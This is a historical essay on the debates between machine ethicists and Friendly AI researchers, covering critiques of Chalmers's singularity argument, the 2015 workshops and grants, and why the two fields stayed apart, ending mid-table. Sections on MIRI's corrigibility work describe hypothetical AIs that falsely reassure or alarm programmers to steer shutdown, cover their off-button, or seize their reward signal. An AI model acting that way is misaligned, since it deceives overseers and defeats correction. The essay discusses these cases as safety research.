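The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's argument. In his 2012 reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four that described a singularity as likely, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly skeptical and seven that rejected it. Bringsjord and McDermott were among those who rejected it, and Chalmers credited only them and one other in this group with engaging his argument in detail.

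### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Bringsjord, who directs the RAIR Lab, an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses formal logic to build machines that reason about ethics. The lab's publication list includes a 2021 paper on solving ethical problems by automated argument (RAIR Lab, 2022). Bringsjord believes the human mind will always be superior to such machines.

His case against Chalmers uses the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. It cannot solve some problems, such as determining, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians have defined more powerful machines that could solve this problem, such as one that completes infinitely many steps and then reads the result, but nobody knows how to build one.

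In Chalmers's account, Bringsjord puts Turing machines in a class called M2 and the more powerful machines in a class called M3. He gives one argument about superintelligence and another about human-level AI, which are easiest to follow together:

1. An AI is an ordinary computer program, so it belongs to M2.
2. An M2 machine cannot create an M3 machine.
3. Human minds belong to M3.
4. No AI will therefore reach the human level or build a successor that does.

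The second premise has a simple proof, at least for software. If an ordinary program could write another program that solved the halting problem on an ordinary computer, running the first and then the second would amount to one ordinary program that solved it, which is impossible.

The whole argument depends on the third premise, about human minds. If humans belong to M2, an AI can match them without leaving that class. It could probably surpass them too, as Chalmers pointed out, because M2 would then contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top.

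Bringsjord has defended the third premise at book length. One well-known argument for it starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. People can supposedly see that these statements are true, and so can do something that no such system can. But they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind. Chalmers thought such arguments fail.

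In *Will AI Succeed?*, his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, William Rapaport (2022) wrote that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thinking is not computable. He added that no such argument had won general acceptance, whereas everyone accepts the proof that the halting problem is not computable.

Even if the third premise is true, two other steps in the argument are doubtful. Chalmers argued that if something in nature lifts human minds above the Turing limit, engineers could perhaps use it in a machine, so AI need not stay in M2. He also noted that the second premise covers only what a machine can do with digital inputs and outputs. For example, an ordinary program cannot generate truly random numbers, but a robot running such a program can pick up a Geiger counter and get them from its readings. An M2 robot might similarly build an M3 machine from noncomputable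 physical processes.

### Whether belief in the singularity is a kind of faith

Bringsjord made a different case in Eden and colleagues' book, in a chapter with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". A fideist is someone who believes something important with little or no evidence. The three claimed that nobody had good enough reasons to believe the singularity would happen within a century, though they did not claim it would never happen.

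They borrowed a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, on which a proposition can be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain. They argued that Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, does not reach even the lowest of these grades:

| Grade | Why they thought the premise fell short | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | It is logically possible that human minds belong to M3 and AI to M2 | No forecast is certain in this sense |
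| Evident | Nobody could see human-level AI coming, and a toddler could outdo any computer at language | This was reasonable in 2012, but language models now converse fluently |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The view that human minds exceed the Turing limit might be right | Few experts accept that view |
| Probable | More than 2,000 years after Aristotle's logic, computers still could not program as well as a mediocre novice | AI models now write complex programs |

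The last row contains their main evidence against a merely probable singularity. They conceded that it "isn't much of an argument", so they added that believers could not say how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They did not think speed alone was enough, and wrote that people would not consider aliens superintelligent for playing perfect chess by running a simple method on very fast hardware.

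Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the term "singularity", replied in the same book that a program that could pass Turing's test of conversation and worked much faster than a person would be a clear enough example. He called this "weak superhumanity", because he expected a real superintelligence to differ from people in more than speed. The chess example also counts against Bringsjord and his co-authors on the question of danger, because people would lose every game to the aliens even if they did not admire the aliens' method.

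Bringsjord and his co-authors nearly granted this point in a footnote. They imagined machines that break through all privacy restrictions and exploit all digital information on the planet. They would not call such machines ultraintelligent, because the machines do nothing fundamentally new, but they wrote that this kind of superintelligence "may in fact even be likely to materialize". Such a machine could do a great deal to people, which is what worried Friendly AI advocates.

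The chapter is more convincing as a warning against overconfidence. Someone who gives each of Chalmers's three premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 34 percent. That is too low to justify announcing that the singularity is coming, but it is still a strong reason to prepare for something so important, and preparing does not require faith.

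Bringsjord's skepticism about superintelligence comes from his philosophy of mind, not his machine ethics. A robot that checks its plans against a logical code needs only ordinary computation, so he could build such robots whether human minds belong to M2 or M3. He does apply a similar standard to both subjects, wanting formal proof that a robot will behave well and deductive arguments from believers in the singularity. Vinge answered that pure reasoning of this kind is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

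### McDermott on temptation

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was skeptical about both machine ethics and the singularity. In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), his chapter in the Andersons' anthology, he argued that ethical behavior is extremely hard to automate. He wrote that automating it requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough.

McDermott based his argument on temptation. Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain in their introduction to that part of the anthology that his standard case of an ethical dilemma is someone who knows what is right but has a selfish reason to do something else. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose, for example, may know she should report it but be afraid of losing her job. A robot that made the same mistake could report it without a struggle, because it would have nothing to fear. McDermott attributed human dilemmas and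 regrets to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, which he thought engineers were very unlikely to reproduce. He therefore considered it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a machine complex enough to act morally or immorally.

The Andersons replied that few ethicists would accept this definition. An ethical dilemma is normally one in which a person isn't sure which action is right, and MedEthEx was built for such cases. Colin Allen had made a related point in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), saying that the conflict between selfish inclination and duty assumes a psychology that artificial agents may not have.

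Under McDermott's definition, a woman so honest that she is never tempted to steal would face no dilemma about stealing, but most people would consider her at least as moral as someone who has to resist the urge. Immanuel Kant called a will that never wants to do wrong a "holy will", and Alejandro Rosas titled his Birmingham paper "The Holy Will of Ethical Machines". Yudkowsky wanted something close to this in a Friendly AI, which would keep its good goals because it had no wish to change them.

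### McDermott on limits to intelligence

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) questioned whether a series of ever better machines has to lead to superintelligence. The journal printed a faulty draft of the article after a misunderstanding, and he later put a corrected version online.

According to Chalmers, McDermott first objected on mathematical grounds that each AI could be more intelligent than the last without any ever passing a certain limit. If the first AI scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors gain 20 points, then 10, then 5, and so on, none ever reaches 140. Chalmers answered that his definition ruled this out, because he counted a machine as the next step only if it improved on the last one by at least a fixed amount.

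This answers the objection as stated, but Chalmers still had to show that machines could keep making steps of that size. He relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a machine's intelligence leads to a proportional increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for AI++ and thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on this issue.

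A member of one of Chalmers's audiences had parodied the thesis by imagining a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because the human brain limits how much any teacher can achieve. Machines can get new hardware and new designs, so their limits may be much further away, but the example shows that self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. Thorstad (2024) later developed the same kind of doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

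McDermott also objected that no method of improvement can go on forever. Chalmers replied that he needed a single method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent machines would find new methods for the later steps.

McDermott also mentioned P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that the conjecture is probably true, but pointed out that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Such a program would not need to solve every hard problem quickly, since humans cannot either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this reply.

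Chalmers's best reply to McDermott relied on speed and numbers. According to Chalmers, McDermott accepted that machines somewhat more intelligent than people are possible. Chalmers imagined a machine that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. That would take an enormous increase in speed, but a much smaller one would be enough to change the world. A few hundred of the machines McDermott accepted as possible, running 1,000 times faster than people, would do five years of work in less than two days, even if no machine ever became more intelligent.

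McDermott also thought that people should worry more about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. He may be right, but people can work on several problems at once. Chalmers suggested that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it, which would leave millions of people to work on environmental problems.

McDermott's skepticism about what goes on inside a moral agent is independent of his skepticism about how far a series of improvements can go. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would never be tempted, because it has no sense of duty that could conflict with its desires. It could still kill everyone, even though it could not act immorally by McDermott's definition.

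McDermott's views together also imply that people might have to live with machines more intelligent than themselves before anyone knows how to make an ethical one. If an ethical machine requires solving all of AI and perhaps more, people will not have one before they have human-level AI, and McDermott allowed that machines could go somewhat beyond that level.

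## Shared workshops and funding, 2014–2015

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that Brundage reviewed, in 2014. Until then machine ethicists and Friendly AI advocates had answered each other mostly in print. In January 2015 some of them met at a private conference in Puerto Rico, and others at a workshop in Texas. That summer MIRI and several machine ethics projects won grants from the same program.

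### Machine ethics in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's twelfth chapter is about the value-loading problem, his term for how to give a machine a goal so that the machine actually pursues it. He goes through the possible techniques one at a time, and several match strategies machine ethicists already had.

Explicit representation, in which programmers write out the goal in full, is the top-down approach. Bostrom thinks it might work for simple limits on what a machine tries to do, but not for anything as complicated as human values. His example is happiness, which a programmer has to define in terms of the program's basic operations. A philosopher's definition only replaces one vague word with several others.

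Bostrom also doubts the bottom-up methods. An evolutionary search might produce a machine that passes every test but has the wrong goal, and a machine that learns from rewards might take control of its own reward signal. He sees more promise in value learning, in which the machine treats human values as unknown, collects evidence about them and acts on its best estimate.

He sets aside the limited, gradually improving morality that Wallach and Allen wanted for trains and hospitals. His main concern is a machine that could overpower everyone else, and whose morals people might get no second chance to improve. He also doesn't try to settle which moral theory is correct. In the next chapter, he considers leaving that question to the machine, for instance through CEV or an instruction to do whatever is morally right. This avoids building in today's moral mistakes, but leaves the machine to do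 most of the work that machine ethicists were trying to do themselves.

### The 2015 workshop on AI and ethics

The First International Workshop on AI and Ethics took place in Austin, Texas, on January 25, 2015, as part of AAAI's annual conference. The Andersons and MIRI both took part. A presenter's report, the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), discusses both groups' work. In Hokkaido University's *Morality here and there* (2015), another participant recalled talking to both Andersons about the state of machine ethics. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that the workshop had accepted MIRI's paper, and MIRI later added the slides from Nate Soares's presentation.

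According to the University of Liverpool report, nearly all the talks discussed the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. Researchers asked, for example, whether a computer advising that person may lie about who is on the track.

### The Andersons' principle from agreed cases

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) proposed that a machine should follow principles drawn from cases on which ethicists agree. They expected plenty of agreement, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. As Susan Leigh Anderson had in 2011, they wanted to keep machines from making decisions where ethicists disagree.

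A newer program, GenEth, extends the method behind MedEthEx to any subject. It starts without a list of duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma, gives examples and says which action is right in each, and GenEth infers the duties from the examples' features. If two examples have identical features but the ethicist has judged them differently, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a judgment, add a feature that distinguishes the two examples, or score an existing feature more finely.

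The Andersons illustrated this with a car that can take control from its driver. They scored each action on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The car should take control if the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to a hospital.

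Six such cases produced a principle with five conditions, any one of which makes an action preferable to the alternative. One condition is that the action scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane, and another is that it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.

These two conditions can conflict. If a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer back into its original lane, steering back scores higher on staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control scores higher on preventing harm. Under the principle, each action is therefore preferable to the other. The Andersons acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything and expected further cases to refine the principle. Adding this case would make GenEth qualify the lane condition, but someone has to think of the case before it happens on the road.

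The method lets people check the car's decision, because the car can report which condition led to it and which of the ethicists' cases that condition came from.

### MIRI's study of agents that accept correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, assumed that programmers will probably get a complex goal wrong the first time. They called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. Such an agent must do at least the following:

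- let its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably help them
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes making sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too

Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. A machine that maximizes a score will usually get a higher score if it keeps running with the same goal, so it has an incentive to resist a change even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

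Soares and colleagues argued that penalizing a machine for deception would give it a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception does not cover. They compared the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They said the aim should be a machine with no incentive to resist, rather than "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

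They studied the problem in a simple model with a shutdown button. The machine acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. If nobody presses the button, the machine gets points for its normal goal. If somebody does, it gets a fixed number of points for shutting down, which the programmers have to choose.

An invented example shows why the choice is difficult. The normal goal is worth 100 points, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. For 10 points' worth of effort, the machine can either reassure them falsely, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. The effort counts only if the machine keeps running. The last three columns give the machine's average score for three possible values of shutting down:

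| Action | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown worth 50 | Shutdown worth 100 | Shutdown worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 50% | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| Reassure them falsely | 10% | 86 | 91 | 96 |
| Alarm them | 90% | 54 | 99 | 144 |

If the machine's normal goal is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 50, the machine does best by deceiving its programmers. If shutting down is worth 150, it does best by alarming them, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. If shutting down is also worth 100, it does best by leaving them alone.

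Balancing the two scores removes the incentive to interfere but does not make the machine corrigible. A machine that scores the same whether or not the button is pressed has no reason to repair the button or build one into a successor. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and concluded that nobody had yet shown that any met all the requirements.

### How the two papers fit together

The Andersons wanted to find out what a machine should do, while the MIRI team wanted to ensure that people could change a machine that does the wrong thing. In these papers, each group assumed something that the other examined. The Andersons' principle can improve only if the machine lets people replace that principle with a better one, which is no problem for a car but might be for a superintelligence. The MIRI team assumed in its model that programmers already have a first attempt at a goal, and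 the Andersons had a method for producing one in a narrow subject.

At least one machine ethicist in Austin understood a problem that MIRI was investigating and described it without mentioning superintelligence. According to the University of Liverpool report, many participants favored machines that give every option a single score and choose the highest. During training, such a machine might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option. The presenter said that MIRI was investigating this issue.

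The presenter's team at Liverpool had built what MIRI warned against, a separate ethical layer that filters a robot's choices. In the experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield that inspired the design, the filter removed every option that would let a person fall into a hole, so the robot moved to block the person's way. The Liverpool team proved mathematically that its own filter worked as the programmer intended. The filter is a reasonable safeguard for a robot that cannot look for ways around it, but MIRI's objection applies to machines that can. Others at the workshop already doubted that a separate layer would work in more complex situations.

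### Who went to Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held its first AI conference in San Juan on January 2–5, 2015. The participants included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Bill Hibbard, whose paper the 2005 symposium had rejected. The institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), also includes two leading machine ethicists, Wendell Wallach and James Moor, but not the Andersons or Colin Allen.

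Wallach's biography on the list described *Moral Machines* as a map of a field "variously called machine ethics, machine morality, computational morality, or friendly AI". He had used much the same words in 2008, though he and Allen had since described two separate communities.

The conference program, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), does not list Wallach or Moor as a speaker or panelist, but it leaves some panelists unnamed. The organizers scheduled the question of whether Friendly AI was possible for a session on the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. They put AI ethics in a session on law the next morning, where the speakers were a moral psychologist, a specialist in the ethics of war and a law professor. What Wallach and Moor said in discussion is unknown, because the conference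 allowed no press and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission.

### The 2015 grants

After the conference, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on global risks, recommended another $1,186,000. About 300 research teams applied for roughly $105 million in total, and on July 1 the institute announced 37 awards.

Four of the awards in the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2016) went to projects that clearly belong to machine ethics:

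| Recipient | Project | Amount | Share of listed grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi, University of Padova | Safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decision-making | $275,000 | 4.1% |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke University | Building ethics into robust AI | $200,000 | 3.0% |
| Daniel Weld, University of Washington | Computational ethics for planning under uncertainty | $200,000 | 3.0% |
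| Wendell Wallach, Yale University | Control and responsible innovation in autonomous machines | $180,000 | 2.7% |
| Total | | $855,000 | 12.8% |

The percentages are based on the sum of the 37 listed grants, $6,704,830. The institute has also given totals of $7.1 million and $6.5 million, but the four projects' share is about 12 or 13 percent of any of these totals. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell received $342,727 for work on "value alignment and moral metareasoning", which could belong to either field. Including his grant raises the share to about 18 percent. MIRI received $299,310 for two projects, one of which included further work on corrigible agents. The largest grant by far was $1.5 million for a research center under Bostrom.

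Machine ethics therefore did fairly well, but most of its money went to computer scientists who had not helped found the field. The Andersons are not on the list, and it is unclear whether they applied.

Conitzer's project was close to the Andersons' work. His team planned to identify features that affect people's moral judgments, such as rights, family roles and past promises, and to build them into an AI system. The team hoped this would lead to "highly-advanced AI systems acting ethically", according to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. They also proposed using surveys and machine learning, so the evidence would come from ordinary people as well as ethicists.

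Wallach's grant was for bringing researchers together, the kind of collaboration he and Allen had asked for in 2012. He planned three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, followed by a special report and two public symposia. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, people working on safe and ethical machines often did not know about related efforts in other fields, so they missed gaps in their own research or repeated one another's work.

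### Wallach's view of superintelligence after 2008

Wallach's book *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control* came out in June 2015. It is about emerging technologies in general, not just AI. Wallach advised people to watch for inflection points, stages in a technology's development when they can still change its direction.

He applied this idea to superintelligence in a 2016 Carnegie Council interview, *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that people discussed superintelligence as if it would arrive in a single jump, when there would be many stages at which society could decide whether to continue. He had made nearly the same objection in 2008, when he asked how anyone would "get from here to there". He still considered superintelligence "a very distant prospect" and said that he and many others doubted it was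 achievable.

He had changed his view on whether to start work early. In 2012 he and Allen had questioned whether anyone would develop stable goal systems. In the Carnegie Council interview, he praised engineers already working on control, arguing that by the time people know whether superintelligence is possible, it may be too late to learn how to manage it. He added that their work would also help with nearer-term problems.

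Wallach had some stake in this, since he held one of the grants and said that warnings from Musk and others had brought people like him a lot of attention. But his argument does not depend on that, and it answers the objection his 2012 reply had left open. His hope for inflection points is less secure because it requires the stages to be slow enough for people to notice and act on them, which a rapid intelligence explosion might not allow.

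### What the meetings and grants led to

The Austin workshop became a regular event. The call for the second workshop, the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), listed both "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" and mechanisms for moral behavior among its topics. A *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) followed in San Francisco. In 2018 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, started a full conference. According to AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018), the Future of Life Institute was one of its sponsors and Wallach sat on a panel about superhuman intelligence.

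Another mixed meeting was a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York in July 2016. Its organizers included Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who had received a grant to work on a code of ethics for AI research. According to the program for Oxford University's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, three talks took place the same afternoon. Soares spoke on how machines could learn values, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that the singularity may never be near, and Yampolskiy presented a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI.

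Conitzer's team published a paper on moral decision-making frameworks in 2017 and then worked on kidney exchanges, which match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists a project to adapt a matching algorithm to human values, along with an online game about who should get a kidney.

The ideas in the two Austin papers developed separately. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz implemented the case-based method in a simulated robot and a real one. The shutdown problem reached academic philosophy later, when Elliott Thornley of Oxford urged philosophers and decision theorists to work on it, though he described it as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

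## Why the two communities stayed mostly apart

By the end of 2014, people close to MIRI described the separation as a fact. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) wrote that there had in practice been "two separate communities doing research on automated moral decision-making". One concentrated on advanced AGI and the other on more immediate uses of AI. Sotala worked at MIRI, but he and Yampolskiy cited people from both communities for this claim, including Allen and Wallach.

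The two communities stayed mostly apart because they disagreed about the future of AI, worked on different problems, belonged to different institutions, doubted each other's competence, and did not read each other's work. The difference in problems probably mattered most, because it remained after the other barriers had begun to weaken.

### Different forecasts

Allen and Wallach gave this explanation themselves in 2012. Yampolskiy and Fox were among those who expected fast progress. They thought a machine of roughly human ability would probably soon become superhuman, so they considered superintelligence even more important to study than weaker AI.

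Forecasts matter here because the speed of AGI's development affects which methods could work. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished two ways AGI might develop. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep working with them. This might allow "incremental machine ethics", in which engineers solve moral problems gradually without first needing a complete theory of ethics. The Andersons, and Wallach and Allen, hoped to proceed roughly this way.

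Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that a slow start could be misleading. Suppose each improvement to an AI takes 100 days of human work, and machines can do any part of that work almost instantly. The next improvement takes 50 days if machines take over half the work, and one day if they take over 99 percent. People who had seen only the early stage would reasonably but wrongly expect progress to stay gradual.

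However, machine ethicists' interest in Friendly AI was not closely tied to how soon they expected superintelligence. Torrance's case for Friendly AI did not depend on a singularity being near, and Wallach praised early work on control even though he thought superintelligence was very distant.

The two groups could also have argued together for safer machines without agreeing about the future. MIRI (2014) published notes on a January 2014 conversation between Muehlhauser and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford. Steinhardt thought cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the difficulty of its arguments. He would have argued for AI safety by pointing out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems and that badly engineered ones cause harm. Wallach and Allen had defended machine ethics in nearly the same way. Muehlhauser replied that he had once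 drafted an article along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about the approach.

### Different problems

The most detailed record of how MIRI saw its task comes from a strategy meeting on October 27, 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the edited transcript.

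Yudkowsky estimated that about 10 percent of the work on a Friendly AI would be getting the "meta-utility function" right, which is the rule the machine uses to work out what to value. The other 90 percent would be building the rest of the AI so carefully that this rule kept working while the machine improved itself. If he was right, machine ethicists could have solved their whole problem without doing any of that 90 percent.

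The other 90 percent also proved hard to explain at the meeting. Yudkowsky asked for a machine that pursues a goal but does not try to stop people from switching it off, the problem Soares and colleagues later studied. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks a signal every thousand steps and stops if the signal is 1. He was certain that specialists in program verification had already solved minor variations of this.

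Yudkowsky answered that this described the computer, not the mind running on it. A machine that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks has a reason to put its hand over the button before anyone can press it, because stopping would leave the stack lower. The signal would then never change to 1, and nobody could switch off the machine even though Steinhardt's program worked exactly as he had specified.

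After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem, but he did not think it was the right one to work on yet. He was a computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky many times. A philosopher who read about the same problem in a short conference paper would have had even more trouble seeing why an ordinary safety mechanism was not enough.

The two tasks still overlapped in the remaining 10 percent. One dispute at the meeting was about Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over her feeding tube until she died in 2005. Yudkowsky thought an AI would not learn on its own to judge whether she was a person in the way people would want. An AI that expects objects to fall upward will notice its mistake when its predictions fail, but an AI with the wrong idea of a person can predict everything correctly and never notice.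 Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought "person" was a natural category, the kind an AI forms while learning about the world.

Medical ethicists have argued about such cases for decades, and the Andersons had already drawn a principle from ethicists' judgments about patients who refuse treatment. Nobody at the meeting mentioned their program. If Yudkowsky was right that an AI would not pick up such distinctions by itself, he needed a way to get them from people, and the Andersons had at least tried one.

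Outside critics saw the overlap more readily. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in 2011, discussed Friendly AI and armed military robots together under the heading of "machine morality". One of its examples is a robot babysitter meant to do what people ask without causing harm. When a child asks for ice cream, the robot has to consider the child's diet, whether the child has eaten dinner, what the parents would want, and whether ice cream is the only way to cheer up a very sad child. To be certain of acting well, it would first have to settle open questions in medicine and child psychology. Even a machine whose goals never changed would need this kind of judgment, which machine ethicists studied.

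Most of the two communities' work was separate because their main problems differed, but this does not fully explain why they had so little to do with each other where those problems overlapped.

### Institutions, publication and funding

Machine ethicists mostly worked at universities, where jobs and grants depend on publications. MIRI worked differently. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky planned to write up the field's unsolved problems soon, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Muehlhauser listed "trying out grant writing to see if that works" among his tasks, though public grants had supported machine ethics since its first symposium.

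Even work in an academic style could appear where few academics would see it. Muehlhauser wrote part of a book, *Ethics and Superintelligence*, in the manner of contemporary English-language philosophy, then posted the draft on LessWrong and asked the forum's members for comments.

Secrecy was a more serious barrier, because a university researcher can hardly build a career on results they aren't allowed to publish. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for a small team and had to become an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser explained that people could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an ordinary, unsafe AGI, so MIRI might need to keep some of it private.

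Yudkowsky also thought MIRI had to make a problem very precise, which meant solving at least half of it, before handing it to academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics learn to formalize problems themselves.

But these barriers were lower than they look. Bostrom and Yampolskiy held university posts, and SIAI's researchers published chapters with Oxford University Press and Springer. Muehlhauser told the others that he saw engaging academia in the problem as a large part of his daily work, and Yudkowsky had just given a lecture at MIT.

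The participants disagreed about which academics MIRI should approach, but none of them suggested machine ethicists. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers and suspected that it simply took whichever academics would listen. Steinhardt described the choice as one between mathematicians and others. He added that MIRI was not engaging with "entire fields of academia", each of which probably had at least one good idea.

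MIRI continued to move toward the universities. After Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the biggest change would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". The two groups' research still developed separately after the shared meetings and grants of 2015. If institutions had been the main cause of the separation, closer contact should have brought the research closer together.

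### Doubts about each other's credibility

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of machine ethics. He told the 2013 meeting that Bostrom had asked for his help with a handbook chapter that had to cover the field, which became *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2014). Yudkowsky struggled to think of an interesting example from existing technology. He finally imagined a bank whose program is not allowed to use race but still rejects Black applicants because it has learned to use something that correlates with race.

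He was surprised to hear later that something very similar had happened, but he still considered the case "extremely crude and basic". He said there was no pressure to do machine ethics in general and that its problems were "just not very interesting or complicated". He was judging the field by how difficult its theoretical problems were. Unfair loan decisions are important because of the harm they cause, even if the explanation is simple, and AI ethics researchers later spent a great deal of effort on them.

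Yudkowsky's doubts extended to academics in general. He said that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI almost never tried to break them, as computer security experts do with their own systems, and he did not expect academics to do so either. He also said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, which had tried to interest academics in the dangers of nanotechnology and, in his view, failed.

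The others gave him three good answers, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript:

- Steinhardt said that his own academic adviser yelled at him for not criticizing his ideas enough.
- Karnofsky said that people say foolish things about any subject they have hardly thought about, and become much smarter about it once it turns into a respected field.
- Amodei objected that Yudkowsky was judging academics only by what they said about Friendly AI, although the value of that field was part of what they were debating.

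Karnofsky thought academics lacked only "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing problems for their importance. If he was right, the remedy was to persuade them that the problem mattered, and machine ethicists were a promising audience because they already cared about how machines behave.

Critics of Friendly AI could be just as dismissive. The New Atlantis essay calls most Friendly AI theorists' "apparent ignorance of over two millennia of serious ethical inquiry" astonishing. The charge was too sweeping, since Shulman and colleagues had published a partial taxonomy of philosophers' consequentialist theories two years earlier. Outside critics wrote the essay, so it is also weak evidence of what machine ethicists thought.

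Machine ethicists themselves showed fewer signs of contempt. The 2005 symposium rejected Hibbard's paper on superintelligence, but apparently not because of its subject. Allen and Wallach were skeptical about the singularity but still encouraged the two communities to work together. The Andersons avoided superintelligence because they worried about the reputation of machine ethics, which other researchers already regarded as science fiction. They could have had this worry and still respected the work on superintelligence.

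These doubts mattered most in Yudkowsky's case because he led MIRI's research, but not everyone on his side shared them. Muehlhauser and Shulman both wrote papers for machine ethicists and treated the field as worth improving.

### How much each side read

In 2011 Muehlhauser complained that people on LessWrong showed surprisingly little interest in the academic literature on some of the forum's central topics, and seldom cited it. He noted that Yudkowsky had listed scholarship among the virtues of rationality. To help, Muehlhauser wrote an introduction to machine ethics with links to a dozen papers.

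Another LessWrong post, the *AI risk bibliography draft*, lists works about how likely AI risk is and what people could do about it. It omits most of the machine ethics literature, including only articles that discuss AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The rule is sensible for a reading list on one subject, but someone who relied on the list would probably never have heard of MedEthEx.

A small count of references shows whether formal papers followed the same pattern. It covers three works from the Friendly AI side and one by the machine ethicist Torrance, and it counts each cited work once. For the Friendly AI works, it includes only references from outside SIAI about giving machines moral judgment, and excludes works about superintelligence and general discussions of Asimov's laws. For Torrance, it includes only works by SIAI's researchers.

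| Work | Part counted | References to the other group |
|---|---|---|
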